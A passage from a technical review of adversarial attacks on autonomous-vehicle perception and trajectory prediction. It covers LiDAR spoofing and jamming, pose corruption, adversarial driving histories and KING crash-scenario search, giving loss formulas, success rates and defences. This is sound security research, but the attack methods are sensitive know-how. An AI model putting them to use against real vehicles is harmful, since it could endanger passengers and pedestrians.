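These changes in driving are small. Stack A's average sideways acceleration under attack is less than a tenth of the 3 m/s² comfort threshold. An average can hide a few seconds of hard braking. But the researchers don't report a collision rate, so there is no evidence that the shapes made crashes more common.

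Another experiment shows why a detection score alone can be misleading. On ten scenes, a search that targeted only detection cut average precision from 88.7 to 69.6, but average sideways acceleration fell slightly, from 0.261 to 0.239 m/s². Using the full objective cut average precision only to 75.4 but raised sideways acceleration to 0.411 m/s². Missing a vehicle often has little effect on the planner's path if that vehicle isn't in the way.

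#### Ordinary vehicles cause similar failures

The researchers also tried each of the 746 vehicles in their library in the scene from the mesh comparison. The worst one reduced average precision to 52.7, almost as low as ADV3D's 50.3, so at least in that scene, the detector's weakness didn't depend on an invented shape. The optimiser's main advantage was speed, since it took about 20 GPU hours compared with 147 for the whole library. Even so, each closed-loop run took about 12 minutes of GPU time, while AdvSim's open-loop runs took about three seconds.

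Making a car brake this way would take a lot of effort, because an attacker would have to build or find a suitable vehicle and drive it in front of the target. ADV3D is much more useful as a diagnostic test, since unusual vehicles are common enough on real roads and a driving system should handle them whether or not anyone means harm. ADV3D leaves open whether training on the shapes would help.

### Adding an obstacle with false laser returns

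A LiDAR measures distance by timing a laser pulse's return. A basic receiver can't distinguish the reflection of its own pulse from a similar pulse fired by someone else, so an attacker can create a point where there is no object. This is called spoofing. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) investigated whether spoofed points could make Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving stack, detect an obstacle about five metres ahead.

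#### Why random points failed

In the laboratory, Cao and colleagues could reliably add about 60 points within a horizontal angle of eight degrees. At five metres, that angle covers a width of 70 centimetres. The back of a car at the same distance fills about 20 degrees, and a real vehicle can return as many as a thousand points.

Cao and colleagues merged their false points with real street scans on a computer. They replayed recorded patterns, moved them to 100 directions around the car, and tried 100 random patterns of 160 points each. Apollo didn't report a false obstacle in any of these tests.

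Apollo divides the area around the car into a grid of 512 by 512 cells and summarises each cell with a few features, such as the number of points and their greatest height. A neural network uses these features, rather than the raw points, to estimate how likely each cell is to belong to an obstacle and how confident the detection is. Apollo then groups the likely cells and discards groups with low confidence. Random points rarely produce features that pass both checks.

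#### Searching for a pattern that works

Cao and colleagues therefore used an optimiser to arrange the points. It could rotate a recorded pattern around the LiDAR, move it nearer or further away, and stretch its height. These changes correspond to what the researchers could do with their laser. The optimiser minimised

L = Σ (1 − p·c) M,

summed over the grid cells, where p is the probability that a cell belongs to an obstacle, c is the confidence, and M is a weight that is highest where the attacker wants the obstacle to appear.

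Gradient descent alone succeeded in only 18.9% of attempts on average. The loss was bumpy at a small scale and nearly flat at a large scale, so small steps got stuck and large steps often went the wrong way. Starting the optimiser from many evenly spaced positions raised the average to 43.3%. Those averages include attacks with only 20 or 40 points, and with 60 points the success rate was about 75%.

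Such a small number of points could be mistaken for a vehicle because the grid loses information about height. Apollo merged the false points with real reflections from the road surface, and one obstacle created with 20 false points contained 283 points after merging. Cao and colleagues suggested removing ground reflections before detection to prevent this merging.

A successful pattern also kept working when the scene changed slightly. With 60 points, it still worked on average in more than 75% of the next 15 frames, which span about a second and a half of driving.

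#### The simulated driving response

Cao and colleagues fed the altered scans to Apollo's simulator. In one scene, the ego vehicle slowed from 43 km/h to a stop within a second. In another, it stayed at a junction after the light turned green because the false obstacle was too close for Apollo to plan a way around it.

The braking figure describes Apollo's decision rather than the movement of a real car, because the simulator had no physics engine and moved the car exactly as planned. Stopping from 43 km/h in one second requires about 12 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can provide. At 6 m/s², a real car would need two seconds and 12 metres to stop. Emergency braking for an absent obstacle could still injure passengers or lead to a rear-end collision.

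Cao and colleagues assumed that the attacker had full access to the detector and could keep a laser aimed at a moving car's LiDAR, but they didn't test the aiming outdoors. Their results show a weakness in Apollo's detector but don't establish that anyone could exploit it on a road. A year later, *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) reported up to 200 stable false points and an attack that needed no access to the detector's internals, but it used the same model of LiDAR.

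### Newer LiDARs at driving speed

Many newer LiDARs vary the timing of their pulses at random, so an attacker can't predict when a false return must arrive. Some also use pulse fingerprinting, which means they send pulses in pairs with a varying gap and ignore returns with the wrong gap. Manufacturers introduced both features to prevent interference between LiDARs, but the features also make spoofing harder.

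Takami Sato of the University of California, Irvine, says in Newswise's *Autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks* that attackers can place points in a chosen pattern only on first-generation LiDARs. Cao and colleagues' attack needs such a pattern, so it doesn't carry over directly to newer sensors. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on LiDAR perception, still includes false objects and treats an attacker who relies on published scan patterns as practical. That assumption is reasonable for older LiDARs but doubtful for ones with random timing.

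Hiding a real object is easier on newer LiDARs. The attacker floods the receiver with pulses that mask the real reflections, and doesn't need to place individual points. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) notes that researchers regard hiding objects as more dangerous than adding them, because it is more likely to cause a fatal collision.

#### Tests with a moving car

*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence about attacks at realistic speeds. On a private road, a person drove a car with a roof-mounted LiDAR towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane. An automatic system at the roadside tracked the LiDAR from up to 110 metres away and tried to hide the pedestrian from it. Previous tests on moving targets had reached only about 5 km/h.

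The table gives results at 60 km/h for two newer LiDARs, each with its own detector. For the LiDAR with fingerprinting, the researchers used a modified attack that relied on partial knowledge of its scan timing. The "missed anyway" columns come from the detection rates without an attack.

| Distance to pedestrian | Attack success, first LiDAR | Missed anyway | Attack success, LiDAR with fingerprinting | Missed anyway |
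|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |

The attack on the first LiDAR clearly worked. Sato and colleagues estimate that a car travelling at 60 km/h needs 20 metres to brake, not counting reaction time. If the pedestrian reappears at that distance, even a half-second delay means the car travels eight metres before braking and can't stop in time.

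For the LiDAR with fingerprinting, the 50% success rate at 20 to 30 metres doesn't show that the attack had any effect, because the detector missed the pedestrian about as often without it. The attack made a large difference beyond 40 metres and a smaller one between 30 and 40. Fingerprinting therefore didn't prevent the attack, but a car might still have detected the pedestrian in time to brake.

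Sato and colleagues also created a false wall in front of a car moving at 60 km/h. They added about 1,000 points on average when the wall was 20 to 30 metres away, many more than the 60 that Cao and colleagues added. However, Sato and colleagues used an older LiDAR with a predictable scan pattern.

#### Tests with a working driving stack

Sato and colleagues then attacked a small vehicle controlled by Autoware, another open-source driving stack. The vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car when there was no attack, but drove into the car when the attack hid it. In a separate test, the vehicle stopped for a false wall and stayed there throughout the attack.

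This shows that spoofing can affect a whole stack on a real vehicle. But the vehicle travelled at no more than 5 km/h in the first test and 15 km/h in the second, and it used an older LiDAR and a simple detector that groups nearby points. No single test combined a newer LiDAR, high speed and automated driving. It is an inference that hiding a pedestrian at 60 km/h would lead to a robotaxi crash, and a commercial robotaxi may have defences that Autoware lacks.

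The attack also has practical limits. Sato and colleagues assumed a straight, flat road and a known LiDAR height, and they describe their equipment as costly. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) argues that spoofing is hard to sustain against moving vehicles because it needs precise aiming and continuous contact, and studies malware inside the LiDAR instead. The tests at 60 km/h weaken the argument about aiming, at least on a straight road. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks, hiding an object leads to a collision only if the attack continues with little interruption and the stack gives the LiDAR more weight than the other sensors.

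Within those limits, hiding objects is a real danger because the attacker doesn't need access to the car or its detector. Adding a fake object of the attacker's choice is still a danger mainly to vehicles with older LiDARs.

### Defences against spoofing

Flooding a LiDAR produces randomly scattered points that look unlike normal data. Sato and colleagues think software could detect this fairly easily, and recommend that the car respond by slowing down. That would make a collision much less likely, although an attacker could still flood the sensor to disrupt traffic.

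Suzuki, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *From Lab to Road*, developed a method that detects attacks from the frequency pattern of the LiDAR's raw timing data. Other researchers check whether objects cast plausible shadows in the point cloud or persist from one frame to the next. Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, point out that such methods can detect an attack but can't recover the real reflections it replaces.

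Recovering the scene after a jamming attack requires data recorded before the point cloud is computed. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes a jammed point cloud as almost random noise, with no structure that could be used to rebuild the street. Its method uses the full waveform, the record of received light over time from which a LiDAR normally extracts a few distances.

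#### A stronger fingerprint

Nonaka and colleagues try to reject false pulses inside the sensor. Ordinary fingerprinting checks only the gap between two pulses, and if an attacker sends enough pulses, some pairs will have the right gap by chance. Their LiDAR chip also varies the relative strength of the two pulses. It accepts a pair only if

|Δt̂ − Δt| ≤ τ and |r̂ − r| ≤ ε,

where Δt and r are the gap and strength ratio that the LiDAR sent, Δt̂ and r̂ are the measured values, and τ and ε are tolerances. Distance and a dark surface weaken both pulses of a genuine pair equally, so their ratio survives the journey.

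In a test with a pedestrian 40 metres away, the method preserved 73% of measurements under attack, compared with none without it. That may be enough for a detector to still find the pedestrian. In Sato and colleagues' tests, which used a different LiDAR, an attack seemed to need to remove at least 95% of a pedestrian's points to hide the pedestrian completely.

The chip isn't yet a working defence. Nonaka and colleagues scanned the scene twice at different laser strengths and applied the check afterwards on a computer. They tested indoors, only against the basic flooding attack, and say that an attacker who relays the LiDAR's own pulses would require a different defence. Fingerprint complexity is also limited because, as Sato and colleagues note, extra pulses either increase the laser power, which may endanger people's eyes, or reduce the LiDAR's range.

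Cameras and radar offer some protection because they don't depend on LiDAR's pulses. Sato and colleagues consider this insufficient on its own, since driverless cars rely heavily on LiDAR and the other sensors have their own weaknesses. Attackers may not need lasers. *PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used electromagnetic interference to manipulate LiDAR output, and a check on incoming light may not stop such an attack.

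### Distorting the cloud through a false position

A spinning LiDAR measures its surroundings gradually as it rotates. If a car travels at 10 m/s and each rotation takes 0.05 seconds, the car moves half a metre between the first and last measurements. The driving software corrects for this using an estimate of the car's movement, which is called motion compensation. *Fooling LiDAR Perception via Adversarial Trajectory Perturbation* (2021) presents an attack called FLAT, which corrupts that estimate without changing the laser measurements.

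The LiDAR delivers each rotation as N packets, each covering a narrow slice of the surroundings. If Pₙ holds the points in packet n, the corrected cloud is

P = [T₀P₀; T₁P₁; …; T_{N−1}P_{N−1}].

The matrix Tₙ rotates and shifts packet n to where its points would be if the car had measured everything from one place. The stack calculates it from the car's estimated position and heading. When an attacker adds an error δₙ, the packet becomes

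(Tₙ + δₙ)Pₙ = TₙPₙ + δₙPₙ.

If every packet has the same position error, the whole cloud shifts together and objects keep their shape. Errors that differ between packets distort that shape. When the cloud is made up of 100 packets, the side of a car ten metres away spans about seven of them, and shifting neighbouring packets by 10 centimetres in opposite directions makes the side look jagged. The displacement caused by a rotation error grows with distance, and a change of 0.01 in one entry of the rotation matrix can move a point 30 metres away by 30 centimetres.

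Because the corrected cloud is a smooth function of the matrices, an attacker with access to the detector can calculate which errors would do the most harm. FLAT repeats the update

δ ← clip(δ + α sign(∇_δ ℒ)),

where ℒ is the detector's loss, α is the step size, and clipping keeps position errors within 10 centimetres and changes to the rotation entries within 0.01. After 20 updates, the researchers measured how well the detector found cars.

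#### How much detection suffered

The table gives average precision, at 70% overlap, for the easiest group of cars in 1,000 nuScenes samples. The random errors had a standard deviation equal to FLAT's limit, so some exceeded it.

| What was changed | Random errors | FLAT |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.4 | 47.4 |
| Position | 17.0 | 11.7 |
| Position, along a smooth curve | Not tested | 12.5 |
| Rotation | 12.3 | 2.4 |
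| Position and rotation | 5.7 | 0.2 |

FLAT almost completely disabled the detector, but random errors caused most of the performance loss. For position, they accounted for 30 of the 36 points lost. The detector had trained on carefully corrected scans and couldn't handle jitter, whether random or deliberately designed.

The same errors also affected a second detector that the optimiser had no access to. Its average score across ten object types fell from 35.4 to 14.8. The score for cars fell from 80.0 to 45.0, and the score for pedestrians fell from 66.9 to 18.6. Pedestrians return fewer points than cars, so small shifts probably destroy more of their shape. The researchers give no results for random errors on this detector, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from FLAT's optimisation.

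FLAT also didn't connect either detector to a planner. ADV3D's results show that a car can lose a lot of detection accuracy and still drive much as before, so the drop in detection scores in FLAT can't be converted into a number of crashes.

#### Could an attacker do this?

The researchers suggest that an attacker could falsify the vehicle's position by transmitting false satellite signals. They didn't test this, and the timing makes it hard to believe. Their data had labels only every half second, so they assumed that one LiDAR rotation took that long. A real rotation takes 0.05 seconds. To give each of 100 packets its own error, an attacker would have to change the estimated position every half millisecond, far faster than ordinary satellite receivers update.

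The smooth curve is more plausible but has the same difficulty. A 10-centimetre drift looks like a speed error of 0.2 m/s over half a second, but 2 m/s over 0.05 seconds, which would disagree sharply with the car's wheel and motion sensors. An attacker who could write directly to the position estimate could avoid these limits, but would already control part of the stack. FLAT is best read as a diagnostic test, and developers should use its lesson to check their detectors with imperfect motion compensation.

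#### Attacks on the position itself

A false position is dangerous if the car relies on it to follow a map. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes attackers recording genuine satellite signals and retransmitting them with a delay to falsify a position. It lists cross-checks between sensors among the defences.

Attackers can also corrupt a car's position estimate through its LiDAR, since many cars locate themselves by matching scans to a map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) uses false laser returns to disrupt the matching. In tests on real ground vehicles, it caused three popular positioning algorithms to make errors of more than 4.2 metres, which is wider than a typical lane. Such an error could take a car off the road or lead it to ignore a traffic light. The threat model is more realistic than FLAT's because the attacker works from outside the vehicle.

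Such attacks often failed in streets and buildings with many distinctive features, because the algorithm had plenty of correct points to match. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), in *D-SLAMSpoof*, made them more effective there by moving the false points over time to mislead the matching. They also developed a defence that compares the LiDAR's position estimate with one from inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. A laser can't alter those measurements, so the defence detects the attack from a sudden disagreement between the two estimates. It then limits the drift in the car's estimated position.

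## AdvDO and a physical test: misleading trajectory prediction

A self-driving car's prediction module usually forecasts each vehicle's path from a second or two of that vehicle's recent movement. Another vehicle can therefore cause a wrong forecast just by moving in a particular way, without interfering with the car's sensors.

Small movements matter because a forecast extends them into the future. Suppose a van is driving at 10 m/s in the lane beside the ego vehicle, and its heading drifts by 0.05 radians, or about three degrees. A predictor that extended this heading would put the van three metres to the side, in the ego vehicle's lane, after six seconds. The ego vehicle might then brake for a van that was never going to merge. The opposite error, a forecast that misses a real merge, is more dangerous because it can lead to a collision.

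### Keeping the history drivable

In *AdvDO*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) searched for recent movements, or histories, that a real car could drive but that would mislead a predictor. They assumed a powerful attacker who knows the predictor's internals and the past and future movement of every vehicle in the scene.

It is hard to tell whether a car could drive a given history, because the recorded positions are far apart. AdvDO uses nuScenes data, which has two positions per second, and a car's motion can change a lot between them. An earlier attack took its limits from statistics of the dataset, in which the highest calculated acceleration is over 20 m/s², while a top sports car can reach about 10 m/s².

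AdvDO therefore begins by working out how the vehicle was probably driven:

1. Join the recorded positions with straight lines and fill in points along them.
2. Run the kinematic bicycle model backwards to find the acceleration and curvature at each point.
3. Adjust these control inputs until the model, run forwards, passes close to the recorded positions without extreme values.

No car could follow the corners where the straight lines meet, so the third step rounds them off. It minimises the mean squared distance from the recorded positions plus a penalty, l_dyn, on the vehicle's dynamics.

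In the second stage, AdvDO changes the control inputs to make the forecast worse. The bicycle model turns each set of inputs into a path, the predictor makes a forecast from that path, and the optimiser traces the forecast error back through both to the inputs. KING uses similar gradients to steer vehicles' future actions. Written as a quantity to minimise, AdvDO's loss is

L = −l_obj + α l_col + β l_bh + γ l_dyn.

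- l_obj is the average distance between the forecast and the recorded future.
- l_col averages 1/(d + 1) over the other vehicles, where d is the distance to each one, so it discourages near misses.
- l_bh discourages departures from the original path. It equals z − σ(z) + 0.5, where z is the departure in metres and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.
- l_dyn applies the same formula to heading, speed, acceleration and curvature, each scaled to its allowed range.

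The paper prints a plus sign before l_obj, but the search has to increase that term and reduce the others. l_bh rises almost steadily as the departure grows, reaching 0.77 at one metre, so one metre isn't a firm limit. As printed, l_dyn keeps falling as a value drops below the lower end of its range, so it can't prevent excessive braking by itself. The optimiser, projected gradient descent, enforces the firm limits. After each of its 30 steps, it moves any out-of-bounds acceleration or curvature back to the nearest allowed value.

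A single wrong forecast may do little harm, because the predictor soon replaces it with a new one. AdvDO can therefore lengthen the path and sum the loss over several consecutive forecasts. In its closed-loop tests, one path of ten positions had to mislead the predictor in six consecutive forecasts.

### Effects on forecasts and planners

Cao and colleagues attacked two widely used predictors, AgentFormer and Trajectron++, in 150 nuScenes scenes. Each predictor received two seconds of history and forecast the next six seconds. The table gives results for the versions that also use a map. Its "Older attack" label refers to the earlier method with its limits corrected.

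| Predictor | Attack | Average error | Error at 6 s | Forecasts leaving the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer | None | 1.83 m | 3.81 m | 4.7% |
| AgentFormer | Older attack | 1.88 m | 3.89 m | 4.8% |
| AgentFormer | AdvDO, final state fixed | 2.23 m | 4.54 m | 6.3% |
| AgentFormer | AdvDO, first state fixed | 3.39 m | 5.75 m | 10.4% |
| Trajectron++ | None | 1.88 m | 4.10 m | 7.9% |
| Trajectron++ | Older attack | 1.93 m | 4.26 m | 8.3% |
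| Trajectron++ | AdvDO, final state fixed | 2.48 m | 5.57 m | 11.3% |
| Trajectron++ | AdvDO, first state fixed | 3.20 m | 8.56 m | 15.9% |

The older attack has little effect when its paths must be drivable. AdvDO is much more effective. Its stronger version starts the vehicle exactly where the recording does, whereas AdvSim can move the vehicle by several metres. But AdvDO is much weaker when the vehicle must end its history in the recorded state. AgentFormer's added error then falls by about three quarters, and Trajectron++'s by more than half.

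The attack mainly affects the forecast for the attacker's own vehicle. For other vehicles, the average error was only about 2.0 metres with either predictor. The altered paths looked fairly ordinary. Five licensed drivers reviewed 50 of them and, on average, judged that about two broke traffic rules.

Cao and colleagues connected the predictors to two planners to see whether wrong forecasts caused crashes. One was a rule-based planner that stays near the centre of its lane, and the other used model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly optimises a short sequence of driving actions. In open loop, the rule-based planner collided in 26 of 150 scenes and the MPC planner in 10. In closed loop, where the planners could re-plan every half second, these figures fell to 12 and 7. The MPC planner also left the road in 43 scenes in open loop and 23 in closed loop.

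Re-planning therefore prevented many of the failures, even though the attack in those tests targeted several forecasts in a row. Some of the remaining collisions may not be entirely the planner's fault. In one example, the ego vehicle stopped because of a wrong forecast, and a car replaying its recorded movement hit it from behind. The results don't include a count of collisions without the attack, so we can't tell how many the attack added.

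### When the real future changes too

AdvDO measures prediction error against the recorded future. This is a problem if the altered history leaves the vehicle unable to follow that future. A van that has drifted a metre to the left and now points left may continue left, and a forecast that it will isn't a mistake.

Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*, dealt with this by altering the future path as well as the history, and keeping that path close to the original manoeuvre. They attacked Trajectron++ on 1,024 left turns from a driving simulator, where the forecasts covered only 1.2 seconds.

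| What the attack changed | Average forecast error | Average acceleration | Largest shift in history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.12 m | 0.5 m/s² | None |
| Positions | 4.05 m | 53.4 m/s² | 0.77 m |
| Control inputs | 1.03 m | 1.7 m/s² | 0.84 m |
| Control inputs, with the future constrained | 0.25 m | 0.9 m/s² | 0.15 m |

No vehicle could drive the trajectory produced by the position attack, because the recordings have ten positions per second and moving just one of them by 10 centimetres changes the calculated acceleration by 20 m/s². Changing the control inputs instead makes the trajectory drivable, but three quarters of the remaining error disappears when the vehicle also has to complete its original turn. The most realistic attack still doubles the error, though the extra 13 centimetres would rarely matter to a planner. AdvDO's errors may shrink in the same way, but this experiment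 covers only one predictor, one manoeuvre and a much shorter forecast than AdvDO's.

Schumann and colleagues also tried to hide a collision by searching for a future path that hits the ego vehicle and a history that gives no warning of it. About 72% of the altered future paths led to a collision, while fewer than 2% of the predicted paths did. The largest shift in each history averaged only about 7 centimetres. The missed collisions may reflect the limits of forecasting more than a flaw in Trajectron++, because no predictor can tell from past movement alone that a driver is about to swerve.

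### A parked car that seems to pull out

In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found a way to corrupt the recorded motion history of a car parked at the roadside. Objects placed around the car add real LiDAR points, so the attack needs no laser to create false returns. The extra points make the detector draw the car's bounding box in slightly the wrong place or at the wrong angle. When the box shifts between frames, the tracking software records movement, and the predictor may forecast that the parked car is about to pull out.

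The attack first searches for an error in the parked car's position and heading that would bring its predicted path close to the ego vehicle's planned path. It then looks for an arrangement of objects that produces roughly that error. To keep the first search realistic, Lou and colleagues test a sample of arrangements beforehand and only consider errors similar to those the arrangements cause.

They simplified the search by targeting only the most recent position and heading. When they altered this state, the average distance between AgentFormer's forecast and the ego vehicle's plan fell from 6.3 to 3.9 metres. Altering any earlier state left it at 5.0 metres or more. This fits AdvDO's finding that a vehicle's final state has a large effect on the forecast. Targeting one state also makes the attack less dependent on the ego vehicle's speed, because the objects only need to work when the car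 reaches one chosen point. The search averages over several speeds to allow for differences in the earlier frames.

#### Results on recorded data

Lou and colleagues tested the attack on a full LiDAR stack, with Trajectron++ as the predictor, in 100 nuScenes scenes. With 2,000 queries to the stack, the attack achieved a 63% "collision rate", their term for the share of forecasts in which the parked car's predicted path crosses the ego vehicle's planned path. This rate doesn't count actual crashes. With 100 queries, more than half of the ego vehicle's plans still changed to sudden braking, sudden acceleration or a lane change.

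#### Results with a real car

For the physical test, the researchers placed two small boards near a parked car and drove past in a car with a roof-mounted LiDAR. They counted an attack as successful if it moved the planned path by more than one metre on average.

| Placement of the boards | Successes at 5 km/h | Successes at 10 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the attack, parked car on the left | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
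| Chosen by the attack, parked car on the right | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Best of many sampled placements, parked car on the left | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Random placement never worked in ten attempts, so the choice of location matters. However, Lou and colleagues recorded the sensor data during each drive and ran the software on it afterwards, so the software didn't control the car. The "emergency braking" they report is a planned response, and at 10 km/h a car can stop in less than a metre anyway. The experiment shows that real objects can corrupt a forecast and change a plan, but not what would happen to a car at normal road speeds.

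The effect also fades quickly. Once the car passes the chosen point, the corrupted state becomes part of the older history, and the planner may resume normal driving.

### Driving a precise path or deceiving a detector

AdvDO's attacker has to drive a calculated path in live traffic, and *SoK* identifies precision as the main difficulty with attacks of this kind. At 10 m/s, a driver who is a tenth of a second late is a metre away from the intended position, and AdvDO aims to keep the entire change to the path within about that distance. A computer could control the attacking car more accurately, but the attacker would still need to know how the surrounding traffic would move. AdvDO's tests feed each path directly to the predictor, so they leave out driving errors and the ego vehicle's measurement errors.

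In Lou and colleagues' study, the attacker can prepare in advance, and nothing has to move. But the boards have to be placed accurately too. Shifting them by 10 centimetres reduced the success rate to three in five, and 30 centimetres reduced it to one in five. When the ego vehicle drove a metre to the left or right of its expected line, the attack worked in only five of ten attempts.

This attacker also needs to know more about the software, because the method depends on the detector and tracker as well as the predictor. When Lou and colleagues planned attacks using Trajectron++ and tested them on AgentFormer, at most 31% of forecasts crossed the ego vehicle's path, even though the detector was the one the attacker had planned for. A car that combines LiDAR with cameras would be harder to deceive, and the researchers leave that case to future work.

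The driven attack is harder to carry out, but the parked-car attack requires more knowledge of the target. The parked-car attack is still the more credible threat because the attacker can test and adjust it beforehand and it has at least worked with real objects. AdvDO is the more useful test for a developer, who already has the predictor and can make a simulated vehicle follow any path exactly.

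Two papers from 2026 relax some of these requirements. *DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) needs only the predictor's outputs. Its search starts with a heavily altered history that causes the desired error, then gradually moves it back towards the original, keeping only changes that preserve the error. In 41–81% of cases, it made a vehicle appear to begin a different manoeuvre, with shifts of less than 0.45 metres. But the search may take up to 1,000 rounds and compares each forecast with the vehicle's real future, so an attacker would have to run it in advance on a copy of the predictor. The search also has no motion model. In data with two positions per second, moving one position by 0.45 metres can change the acceleration by 3.6 m/s², so a small shift doesn't guarantee ordinary driving.

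*Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of a false history to cameras. A fixed pattern on a vehicle's surface looks different as the viewing angle changes, so the vehicle seems to drift into the ego vehicle's path. The pattern caused hard braking in up to 87.5% of test scenarios, but the researchers added it digitally to recorded nuScenes images.

### Defences and newer predictors

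A parked car can't turn around between two LiDAR frames, so one defence is to check whether a vehicle's apparent movement is possible. Lou and colleagues calculate the largest plausible change in heading as

Δh_max = v Δt tan(θ_max) / L_w,

where v is the vehicle's speed, Δt is the time between frames, θ_max is the maximum steering angle and L_w is the distance between the axles. If at least two frames exceed the limit, the software replaces the suspicious states with ones from the bicycle model. This check detected 44.5% of attacks and reduced the share of crossing forecasts from 40% to 25%. It might detect more with a stricter limit. The chosen values allow a curvature of 0.62 per metre, about twice the highest that Waymax's developers saw in recorded driving. Lou and colleagues don't report how often the check raises false alarms.

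An existing consistency check detected only 4 of 400 attacks. Running the detector five times with random parts of the network switched off worked better, reducing crossing forecasts from 40% to 18%, but it takes much more computation.

#### Adversarial training

Another approach is to train the predictor on attacked histories. AdvDO's version reduced AgentFormer's average error under attack from 3.39 to 2.54 metres, removing just over half of the error the attack had added. But in normal driving, the share of forecasts leaving the road rose from 4.7% to 8.1%.

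Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, reduced this loss of accuracy on normal histories by training on normal and attacked histories together and adding realistic variations of the recorded paths. With shifts of up to half a metre, AgentFormer's error under attack fell from 5.09 to 2.73 metres, while its normal error rose only from 1.86 to 1.91. With shifts of up to a metre, an MPC planner had ten collisions using the original predictor and none using the retrained one. These attacks moved positions without a motion model, and they raised AgentFormer's error to 8.57 metres, compared with 3.39 for AdvDO. Much of the improvement may therefore be against histories that no car could produce.

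Adversarial training did little against the parked-car attack. Lou and colleagues retrained Trajectron++ on their own attacks, and the share of crossing forecasts fell only from 40% to 35%.

#### Do newer predictors resist attacks?

Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025), in *STEP*, tested several newer predictors on recordings from German roundabouts, using attacks that change control inputs and constrain the future path. With shifts of up to a metre, ADAPT's error rose by 34%, from 1.74 to 2.32 metres, while Wayformer's rose from 1.36 to 10.23 metres and AutoBot's from 1.65 to 14.49 metres.

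The failures of Wayformer and AutoBot are suspiciously uniform. AutoBot's error was about 14.5 metres whether the limit was 25 centimetres or a metre, and even when the attack targeted ADAPT. If the optimiser had found a specific weakness in AutoBot, a weaker attack aimed at a different predictor should have done less damage. The attack process also smooths every path, and these predictors may handle smoothed paths badly. Testing them on smoothed paths without an attack would show whether smoothing causes the errors.

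#### Averaging over noisy histories

Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) tested randomised smoothing in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*. The method adds random noise to 20 copies of a vehicle's history, makes a forecast from each and averages the results, so that an attacker's carefully chosen change to the history has less influence.

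For Trajectron++ on the roundabout data, the strongest attack raised the error from 0.12 to 6.34 metres. The most effective version of the defence, which also added noise during training, reduced the error to 0.93 metres but raised it to 0.50 metres in normal driving. On the simulated left turns, smoothing reduced Trajectron++'s error under the strongest attack only from 2.06 to 2.02 metres. Cao, Xu and colleagues warn that earlier smoothing defences are less effective against attackers who adapt to them.

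On the roundabout data, the choice of predictor mattered more than the defence. Without smoothing, ADAPT's error under the strongest attack was 0.75 metres, lower than Trajectron++'s error with any version of the defence. But in normal driving, ADAPT's error was 0.54 metres, more than four times that of the undefended Trajectron++.

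## KING: steering other vehicles by kinematic gradients

AdvDO can calculate how a vehicle's movements affect the forecast error because the predictor it attacks is a differentiable network. Searching for crashes in closed loop is harder because each attempt also runs a simulator, and many simulators, including CARLA, aren't differentiable. Most researchers therefore used black-box search.

With KING, Hanselmann and colleagues found that gradients can be useful even if the whole simulation isn't differentiable. KING takes gradients only through a kinematic bicycle model of how the other vehicles move. The planner and the graphics still run in every simulated drive, but the search doesn't differentiate through them.

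### One round of the search

A KING scenario lasts 20 seconds, divided into 80 steps of 0.25 seconds. As in AdvSim, the search chooses acceleration and steering for each adversarial agent at every step, which gives 640 numbers for four agents. It works as follows:

1. Start with ordinary traffic, in which a rule-based driver steers the other vehicles along their routes.
2. Simulate the drive. At each step the ego vehicle's planner observes the scene and chooses an action, and the bicycle model moves every vehicle.
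3. Stop if the ego vehicle collides with an adversarial agent. The attack counts only if no adversarial agent has left the road or hit another one.
4. Otherwise, compute the cost and its gradient, adjust the accelerations and steering, and return to step 2 until the computing budget runs out.

Unlike AdvSim's main experiments, this search runs in closed loop.

KING takes its motion model from *Learning to drive from a world on rails* (2021):

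- ẋ = v cos(θ + β)
- ẏ = v sin(θ + β)
- v̇ = a
- θ̇ = (v / r) sin β
- tan β = r tan φ / (f + r)

The dots mean rates of change. φ is the angle of the front wheels, f and r are the distances from the car's centre to its front and rear axles, and β is the angle between the car's heading and the direction in which its centre moves. The model's parameters were fitted to the movements of CARLA's cars, so it approximates how those cars respond to throttle, brake and steering.

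### The three costs

KING minimises

C = φ_ego + λ φ_adv + γ φ_road.

The first cost attracts an adversarial agent to the ego vehicle:

φ_ego = minᵢ (1/T) Σₜ d(ego, i, t),

where d is the gap between the outlines of the ego vehicle and agent i at time t. The minimum selects the agent with the smallest average gap. Without it, every vehicle in the scene would converge on the ego vehicle at once.

The second cost keeps adversarial agents from hitting each other:

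φ_adv = −min(d_min, 1.25 m),

where d_min is the smallest gap between any two of them during the drive. If they never come closer than 3 metres, the cost stays at −1.25 and has no effect on the search. If the gap shrinks to 0.5 metres, the cost rises to −0.5, and its gradient pushes the two vehicles apart.

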